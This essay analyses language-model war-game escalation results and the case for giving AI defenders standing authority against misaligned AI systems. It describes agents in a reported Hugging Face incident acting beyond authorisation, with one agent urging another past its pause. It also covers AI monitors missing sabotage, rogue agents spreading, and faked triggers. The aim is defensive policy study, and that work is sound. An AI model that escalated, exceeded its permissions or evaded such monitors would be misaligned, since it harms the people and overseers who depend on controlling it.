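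Payne's employer, King's College London, announced that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games and that 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic strikes. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. In more than 600 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. After a nuclear move, including a threat, the opponent lowered its level of action only 25 per cent of the time.

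GPT-5.2 escalated much more when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level Payne counts as tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The finding still matters for advance authority, because institutions grant it for situations where time is short. A test without a time limit could make a model look much safer than it would be in use.

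The outcome also depended on which models faced each other. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Knowing how one side's system behaves is therefore not enough to predict an exchange.

### Objections to the scoring and the prompts

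The 95 per cent figure includes every move ranked at 450 or above, even threats ranked at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires anything. The share of games with actual nuclear use may therefore be lower.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was accidental. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents could only escalate, that there were 46 of them, and that they caused two of the three strategic wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Payne reports this too, but at one point he still contrasts Claude's restraint with GPT's willingness to go to the top of the escalation ladder, a contrast the results do not support.

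One-sided accidents are a reasonable model of a false trigger, since a machine can start an attack by mistake but has no similar malfunction that makes peace. Small risks also add up quickly. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident and both sides take one such action on each of ten turns, the chance of at least one accident is 88 per cent. Accidents should be counted separately from deliberate choices.

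A deeper problem is that the game rewarded escalation. On each turn the side with the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won, so a model that escalated was often just playing well. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 held back under them and lost, but they make the absence of concessions less surprising.

The prompts also encouraged aggression. In some scenarios, a player was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated the phrase in its reasoning before making a strategic nuclear threat. One of the two leaders was also described in his profile as unpredictable, ambitious and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This addresses the concern that the profiles produced the differences between models, but the set-up could still have made all of them more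 aggressive.

League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, tested the effect of goals in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their first game, two AI-run nuclear powers with a border dispute set their own aims and avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side extra tactical nuclear weapons did not change that. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and their players described moves freely while Payne's picked from a menu, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs of one fixed model, varying the goals and the menu separately. Until then, their explanation is about as plausible as that of Panda and Reddie (2026), who blame the models' training texts in *I'm Sorry,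 Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Those texts contain much more deterrence theory and official threats than material on how to accept defeat.

If goals are the cause, that is little comfort for deployment, because a system that somebody deploys nearly always has one.

### From a game to a deployed system

These games begin inside a crisis, so at best they measure how often a model escalates once a crisis exists, not the chance that a real system would start a war. If a model escalated wrongly in one crisis out of twenty, a country with one crisis a year could expect a wrongful escalation once in 20 years, and a country with one crisis a decade could expect one once in 200 years.

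The absence of nuclear attacks in a small experiment proves little either. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in 30 simulations each. If the simulations were alike, that result would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an attack rate of nearly one in ten.

Payne's models also had far more freedom than a sensible grant of authority would give them, since they could choose anything from surrender to nuclear war. A system permitted only to disconnect computers cannot launch a missile. As Payne says, nobody proposes letting language models launch nuclear weapons, and several governments have promised to leave that decision to humans. Such models are more likely to be used as advisers. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to approve a model's suggestions with little thought, which in effect leaves the model in charge.

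Finally, the games between language models did not test speed, which is central to Scharre's argument. Both players moved at once, each had as long as it needed to produce its reasons, and nobody tried to stop them during the exchange. An experiment on flash wars would need at least one system that acts within seconds and a human supervisor who learns of the action minutes later and still has a real chance to intervene. RAND's game came closer than the others because its players had to deal with the speed of the machines they had activated.

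## Standing authority for AI defenders against misaligned AI systems

In the war games between language models, neither player needed approval before it moved. A misaligned AI system in the real world could also act without approval, because it pursues something other than what its legitimate principals intend and has no reason to consult them. An AI defender, assigned to detect and stop attacks on people, computers or institutions, would usually have to wait for a person to agree. Authorizing the defender in advance would remove the wait, but it would also let the defender take forceful action before anyone had looked at the case.

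### The argument from speed

The case for granting that permission goes roughly like this:

1. A misaligned AI system may attack, and nobody has to approve its attack.
2. Defenders have to obey the law and answer to somebody, whether they are people or aligned AI systems.
3. Their approval chain takes time, and the attacker gains ground meanwhile.
4. After a long enough delay, defenders as capable as the attacker can no longer catch up.
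5. Institutions should therefore decide before an attack what an AI defender may do without asking.

The most doubtful claim is that defenders cannot catch up, which depends on how fast the attack grows.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". If so, people who start with most of the world's resources and have help from aligned AI could keep most of those resources. Christiano uses this as a premise for other arguments and does not claim to have proved it. Delay could make the assumption fail, because copying a strategy does not help if it works only for whoever moves first.

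Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised a different difficulty in reply to Christiano. An AI that defers to its user also respects the user's mistakes, so it will compete badly against unaligned systems that exploit those mistakes. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which leaves the user unable to copy it. Christiano answered that the user's instruction could be as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". That might keep the AI competitive, but it would place almost no limits on a defender.

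Barten and Martin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay they wrote partly with AI, that the law puts defenders at a disadvantage. The owner of a defensive AI is liable for what it does, so the AI has to act lawfully, while an attacking AI can occupy any server it manages to enter, manipulate people, and hire helpers with stolen money. They also expect the public to be angry at a defender that broke the law, and angrier the more powerful the defender was.

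The defender has advantages too. Barten and Martin mention lawful access to money and staff, public credibility, and cooperation from the authorities. A company that finds a rogue agent on a rented server can call the hosting firm, which may switch the server off. Most of these advantages take hours or days to use, so they help more against a slow attack than a fast one.

Speed also matters more in some takeover scenarios than in others. In what Barten and Martin call a "blitz", a system attacks during or soon after development, starting from inside the laboratory. A rule allowing fast action on the laboratory's own computers would be well placed to stop that. In their other scenario, an AI spends a long time gaining a position in the economy and perhaps the government before one decisive strike. It might do nothing illegal until then, so a defender with instant authority would have no trigger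 for using it.

### What a six-hour wait costs

Suppose a misaligned agent has copied itself onto 10 machines, the number doubles every 30 minutes, and the agent never runs out of targets (these numbers are invented). If the defender needs six hours to get approval, the number doubles 12 times and the agent holds 40,960 machines before the defender can act. If the defender can act after five minutes, the agent holds about 11.

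Whether the defender can still win depends on how fast it can clean machines. An agent that holds N machines and doubles that number every 30 minutes gains about 0.023 × N machines a minute (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 30). Suppose the defender can clean 10 machines a minute and they stay clean. If the agent holds 11 machines, it gains about one every four minutes, and the defender can clean them all in little more than a minute. If it holds 40,960, it gains about 950 a minute, and the defender keeps falling further behind.

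After 2 hours and 43 minutes, the agent holds about 433 machines and is gaining 10 a minute, as fast as the defender can clean them. The defender wins only if it starts before then. Doubling its cleaning speed extends that deadline by only 30 minutes, the time the agent takes to double. To win after a six-hour wait, the defender would need to work about 95 times as fast.

The hypothetical two-hour approval chain from the first section would be fast enough here. The agent would hold 160 machines, and the defender would need about 20 minutes to clean them. Advance authority would prevent some damage but would not decide the outcome.

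| Time the agent needs to double | Machines after five minutes | Machines after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11 | 40,960 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 80 |
| 12 hours | 10 | 14 |

Slower spread removes most of the urgency. If the agent doubled every two hours, the same defender would have almost 15 hours before it could no longer catch up, enough time to consult lawyers and neighbouring companies. Very fast spread can make advance authority useless. The Slammer worm of January 2003, a tiny program with no intelligence, doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, so permission to act within five minutes would have come too late.

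An AI agent that has to bring its own model to each machine must copy far more data than a worm. A 500-gigabyte model file takes 67 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the receiving machine needs enough processing power to run it. An agent can avoid this by running its model in one place and controlling other machines from there, but defenders can then stop all of it by shutting down that one place. The agents that entered Hugging Face ran in OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI could stop. The best-placed defender may therefore be the owner of the computers that run the model, who needs no outside permission to act.

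Late detection also weakens the argument. In the example, suppose that the agent can take over only 50,000 machines and that nobody notices it for five hours. By then it holds 10,240 machines and is gaining more than 230 a minute, which is more than the defender can handle whether or not it must wait for approval. After seven hours the agent holds all 50,000. Detection was also late in the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's alert came after the agents had finished.

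OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A company that follows this advice would do well to spend on detection before spending on ways to authorize action faster.

### What governments and laboratories have granted

No government or laboratory seems to have publicly given AI systems standing authority to act against misaligned AI on other people's computers, or formally proposed doing so. The American and Japanese measures of 2025 and 2026 give powers to officials, companies and police officers. A secret grant could exist, since Eisenhower's advance authorization to use nuclear weapons stayed secret for decades.

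OpenAI has come closest to giving a machine standing authority to act against a misaligned AI system. It is building an automatic stop for tests, which would trigger when staff do not answer and would apply only to its own machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the company's longer-term goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would let a machine act under a standing rule.

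Axios reports that Anthropic is concentrating on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. If such a monitor had held authority to shut systems down, it would have acted reliably against one attack in five.

Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A human operator gives the order, so the product speeds up only the last stage of an approval chain.

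Researchers have gone further than companies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to two kinds of emergency. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise them, though none of them intends harm. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like those of stock exchanges and nuclear reactors. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately resists its operators. Here he recommends that people authorise measures step by step, with more severe measures requiring approval from higher levels of government.

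This puts the fastest enemy under the slower procedure, which seems to contradict the argument from speed. Gruetzemacher's reason is that a circuit breaker works because disconnecting the systems ends the trouble, while an adversary adapts to whatever the breaker does. The measures at the top of his ladder would also cut power and communications for very many people. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for these measures, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

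At the lowest level of severity, where the damage stays within about one data centre, Gruetzemacher lists isolating particular systems and deploying "countermeasure AI" against an adversary, but does not specify who would approve it. Speed and caution conflict less at that level because disconnecting a few machines is a sensible response to either kind of emergency, and responders may not know which kind they face in the first five minutes.

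He also allows an exception at the top of the ladder. If nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, there may need to be a protocol for shutting it down without further orders. This applies Eisenhower's trigger, lost communication, to power stations. A misaligned AI could set it off if it could cut the telephone lines.

Gruetzemacher also discusses a "hunter/killer" AI, suggested by RAND researcher Michael Vermeer, that would search networks for rogue AI and destroy it. Both treat the idea as hypothetical. Vermeer suggested it to contain an outbreak, whereas Gruetzemacher would use it mainly to clean up afterwards, because such an AI cannot cut off a rogue AI's access to computers and electricity.

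Governments have practised for such a crisis in at least one research exercise, which RAND describes in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In four runs, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted a detailed response plan to exist before the crisis. Most people would probably want that after a difficult exercise, and it doesn't settle whether the plan should give AI systems any authority. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a judgement by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, that governments were not ready for a major AI incident within the next one to three years. The paper suggests that AI companies share their own accident scenarios with governments, which could use them to write such plans.

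### A grant in three tiers

The following sketch uses the six parts of a grant to show what limited authority for an AI defender could look like at a company that runs a large network. The limits are invented.

| | The owner's systems | Consenting partners' systems | Anyone else's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The AI defender | The AI defender | A named official; the defender only prepares the case |
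| Trigger | One strong sign that an unauthorised agent is running | Two independent signs, at least one on the partner's own machine | The official's judgement of the evidence |
| Permitted action | Pause programs, isolate machines, suspend credentials | The same, on machines the partner has listed | Whatever the official approves in that case |
| Limits | Nothing irreversible; 50 machines an hour; safety equipment excluded | The same, but 10 machines an hour | No action before approval |
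| Reporting duty | Log at once; page a person within five minutes | The same, and notify the partner immediately | Notify the machine's owner as soon as it is safe |
| Withdrawal | Any duty engineer; lapses after 90 days | Either company; lapses after 90 days | The official can stop the operation at any time |

The cap of 50 machines an hour limits the damage if the defender is wrong, but it also slows the defender down. In the spread example, a defender working at that rate can catch up only if it starts within about 55 minutes, before the agent holds 36 machines. After that, it needs a person to raise the cap. An engineer can decide quickly whether to do so, because the defender has already acted and the engineer can check whether its first 50 decisions were right.

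A defender that acts only on its owner's systems protects the owner more than it stops the outbreak. If half of the agent's copies are on the owner's network and the defender removes them all, the other half replace them in 30 minutes. If the defender could remove 99% of all copies, the agent would need 3 hours and 19 minutes to recover. Partners' consent to act on their systems is therefore worth much more than extra speed, and companies can arrange it by contract in advance.

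The third tier needs a human because of the legal position. Barten and Martin compare defensive AI with five existing kinds of organisation:

- An AI security company could do little outside its clients' servers.
- An AI police force could act only after somebody broke the law, and only on its own state's territory.
- An AI army could act abroad, but another state might treat that as an act of war.
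- An AI security service could act secretly, with the same danger if somebody discovered it.
- An AI sovereign, which takes over the functions of a state, could do whatever the constitution allows, and might need a democratic mandate of its own.

If the owner of a misaligned system agrees to stop it, the legal obstacles largely disappear. Calling the owner is therefore often the fastest lawful option, and the defender can look up the number while an official reviews the evidence. The owner may refuse, though, because he doesn't believe the system is dangerous or because he wants it to take over. Where this approach fails, a government could let a single senior official approve action immediately and report it afterwards, as Obama's Emergency Cyber Actions allowed agency heads to do.

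### Expiry, confirmation and withdrawal

An expiry date should end the defender's permission to take new action but leave its earlier actions in place. If an isolated machine reconnected itself after two hours because nobody had renewed the order, an agent on it could start spreading again. Gruetzemacher makes this point about adversarial incidents, where relaxing containment too early puts responders back where they started. A person should have to release each machine, which takes some staff time after a false alarm.

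The 90-day limit works best if the defender's credentials expire automatically. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. A defender's credentials could work the same way, so that if a manager forgot to renew them, the defender would lose its powers instead of keeping them indefinitely.

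Requiring independent confirmation before a defender acts reduces mistaken actions, but the defender also misses more attacks. Suppose two independent monitors each catch half of all real attacks and raise a false alarm on one in a hundred days without an attack. If the defender acts when either one fires, it responds to 75 per cent of attacks and acts mistakenly on about two in a hundred attack-free days. If it waits for both, it responds to only 25 per cent of attacks and acts mistakenly on one in 10,000 attack-free days. The looser rule suits the owner's laptops, but the stricter one is better for a partner's machines, where a mistake also damages goodwill.

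Those figures assume that the monitors fail independently, and Anthropic's results cast doubt on that assumption. If the monitor had an even chance of catching each attack in each trial, it would miss a given attack in all ten trials about once in 1,024 cases. It missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten. Running the same monitor again would therefore confirm very little. A different kind of detector would provide a better second sign. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is adding deceptive tripwires, which are decoys that legitimate programs have no reason to touch.

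Before it acts, the defender should record the time and its evidence in a log it cannot alter, so that reviewers can check whether the case was urgent.

Staff must be able to stop a defender that has gone wrong, but if withdrawing its authority is too easy, an attacker with one stolen account can switch the defence off. One solution is to let any duty engineer pause the defender over a channel separate from the network it protects, and to require two people to restart it or widen its powers. A pause would page the security team and leave already isolated machines isolated. An attacker who used a stolen account to pause the defender would then gain some time but would also alert the team.

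### A defender that is itself misaligned

An owner who cannot trust one AI system may have no better reason to trust the AI defender, since both may have been trained with the same methods. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and much of their conduct began with tasks they could not do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

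An AI defender that cannot stop an attacker by permitted means might look for forbidden ones. Its grant of authority should therefore let it report that it cannot contain the attack and hand the case to a person, without being penalized for this in training or evaluation.

Other agents could also mislead an AI defender. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A defender has to read an attacker's files and messages to do its work, so it should accept orders only through a separate channel that proves who sent them.

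The main reply to the objection is that strict limits reduce how much the owner needs to trust the defender. Suppose the grant prevents $2 million of damage a year, and a misaligned defender could do $5 million of harm by pausing programs and disconnecting machines. The grant is worthwhile unless the chance of that harm in any year exceeds 40 per cent. If the defender could also erase disks and enter strangers' computers, it might do $5 billion of harm, and the acceptable chance would fall to one in 2,500. Nobody can currently show that a model is that reliable. Firewalls and access controls outside the defender should enforce the limits, because a misaligned defender might ignore instructions.

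Testing can lower the risk further. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1 per cent of their baseline rate when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in production. An owner should therefore test the defender in the exact set-up in which it will hold authority. A good result would still leave some doubt about how the defender would act in emergencies unlike any of the tests.

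These replies do not justify a hunter/killer AI. Gruetzemacher expects it would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it hunted. If he is right, its owner would be releasing a second system that nobody could control and hoping it was aligned.

### Faked triggers

An attacker could fake the trigger by planting a program that behaves like a spreading agent, causing the defender to disconnect healthy machines. Partnerships add to the danger, since an intruder in one company could send false warnings to all the others and make them disconnect from one another.

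The sketch above partly deals with this by requiring a sign on the partner's own machine, so a warning from elsewhere only raises an alert. The hourly cap and the list of excluded equipment limit what a fake can achieve, and the owner can keep the exact thresholds secret and change them from time to time.

When a trigger produces repeated false alarms, it is safer for the defender to bring in a person sooner, and keep the affected machines isolated during the review, than to start ignoring the trigger. Otherwise an attacker could fake the trigger several times and then attack freely. Bringing in a person causes more downtime, which may be unacceptable for a hospital or a power company. Such an organisation might do better with a defender that raises alerts on its most important systems but takes no action there.

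Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker default to disconnection if its own mechanism is compromised. This is clearly right for a data centre running AI experiments, but where people depend on the service, an attacker could cut it off by damaging the breaker.

### Who answers for a mistake

A ship's captain who fires wrongly can face a court-martial, and that risk probably makes captains more careful. Nobody can punish an AI defender that way. If it disconnects a hospital's laboratory and a patient dies, the engineer may say he never saw the decision, his employer may blame the supplier, and the supplier may point to the settings the engineer chose.

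Barten and Martin assume that a human owner is legally responsible for what an AI does. This gives victims somebody to sue but does not show who inside the organisation made the error. The grant of authority can assign responsibility in advance by making whoever signs it responsible for the trigger and the limits, the engineer on duty responsible for what he does after the page, and the supplier responsible if the software departs from its specification.

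This may make managers reluctant to sign, or lead them to set limits so narrow that the grant is useless. Insurance and a legal safe harbour for careful owners could help, though a safe harbour also weakens the incentive to be careful. The problem is smallest on the owner's systems, where the party that takes the risk also suffers most of the loss. It is largest in the third tier, which is another reason for a named human to decide there.

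### Powers that outlast the emergency

The history of nuclear pre-delegation suggests that temporary authority can become permanent, since even McNamara, who opposed the practice, recommended renewing it. Barten and Martin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves threaten citizens. A government that could isolate any computer on suspicion of hosting a rogue agent could use the same power against a newspaper.

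Expiry dates help only if somebody might refuse to renew. An owner could require evidence for each renewal, such as how often the defender acted, how often it was wrong, and how many of its actions could have waited for a person. A defender that has done nothing useful in a year should lose its wider powers. A government should also publish these figures, as far as it can without revealing the triggers.

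Dependence on the defender is harder to deal with. Once it has handled every alarm for three years, the staff may have forgotten how to do so themselves, which would make withdrawing its authority look reckless. Gruetzemacher counts this gradual loss of skill through reliance on AI as a form of accidental loss of control. Over some years, an arrangement meant to stop one misaligned system could leave its owners unable to overrule another. Regular exercises with the defender switched off would preserve some of the skill, but they would also show how much worse people perform than the defender, and a manager might take that as a reason to stop the exercises.

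### Judging the action afterwards

Most of these arrangements rely mainly on review after the event, which works only if the reviewers can tell a good decision from a bad one. An AI defender may act on thousands of small signs within seconds. After the July attack, Hugging Face's staff partly relied on one set of AI systems to explain what another had done.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, riceissa distinguished understanding an action from merely evaluating it, and Wei Dai then refined the distinction. People understand an action if they can follow the reasons for it themselves. They can evaluate it without understanding it by running a procedure, perhaps with help from other AI systems, that returns a score. A review based on such a score is only as trustworthy as the systems that produce it.

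For simple actions, people can still check the facts directly. If the defender isolated a laptop because an unauthorised program was running on it, an investigator can examine the laptop. Reviewers need not examine every case. If one action in ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 will include at least one mistake about 96 per cent of the time. If one in a thousand is wrong, that falls to about 3 per cent. Sampling is therefore far more likely to catch a careless defender than one that rarely does harm but does it deliberately.

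It is harder to establish whether the action was necessary. In the spread example, a defender that acts after five minutes leaves behind 11 infected machines and an interrupted working day, but nobody sees the 40,949 further infections it prevented, so a reviewer might conclude that it overreacted. Investigators could roughly estimate what the defender prevented by keeping a copy of the hostile program and measuring how fast it spreads on an isolated test network. They could not do this for an attack that depended on deceiving particular people.

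The difficulty grows with the defender's freedom to choose its methods. If the defender's strategy is too complicated for its owners to understand, they cannot safely approve it in advance or fairly judge it later. If they allow only strategies they understand, they accept the competitive handicap that Wei Dai described. On the owners' network, pausing and disconnecting are often enough, so a short list of permitted actions avoids most of this problem. But the list might not include an action that would work against an attacker much more capable than any person.
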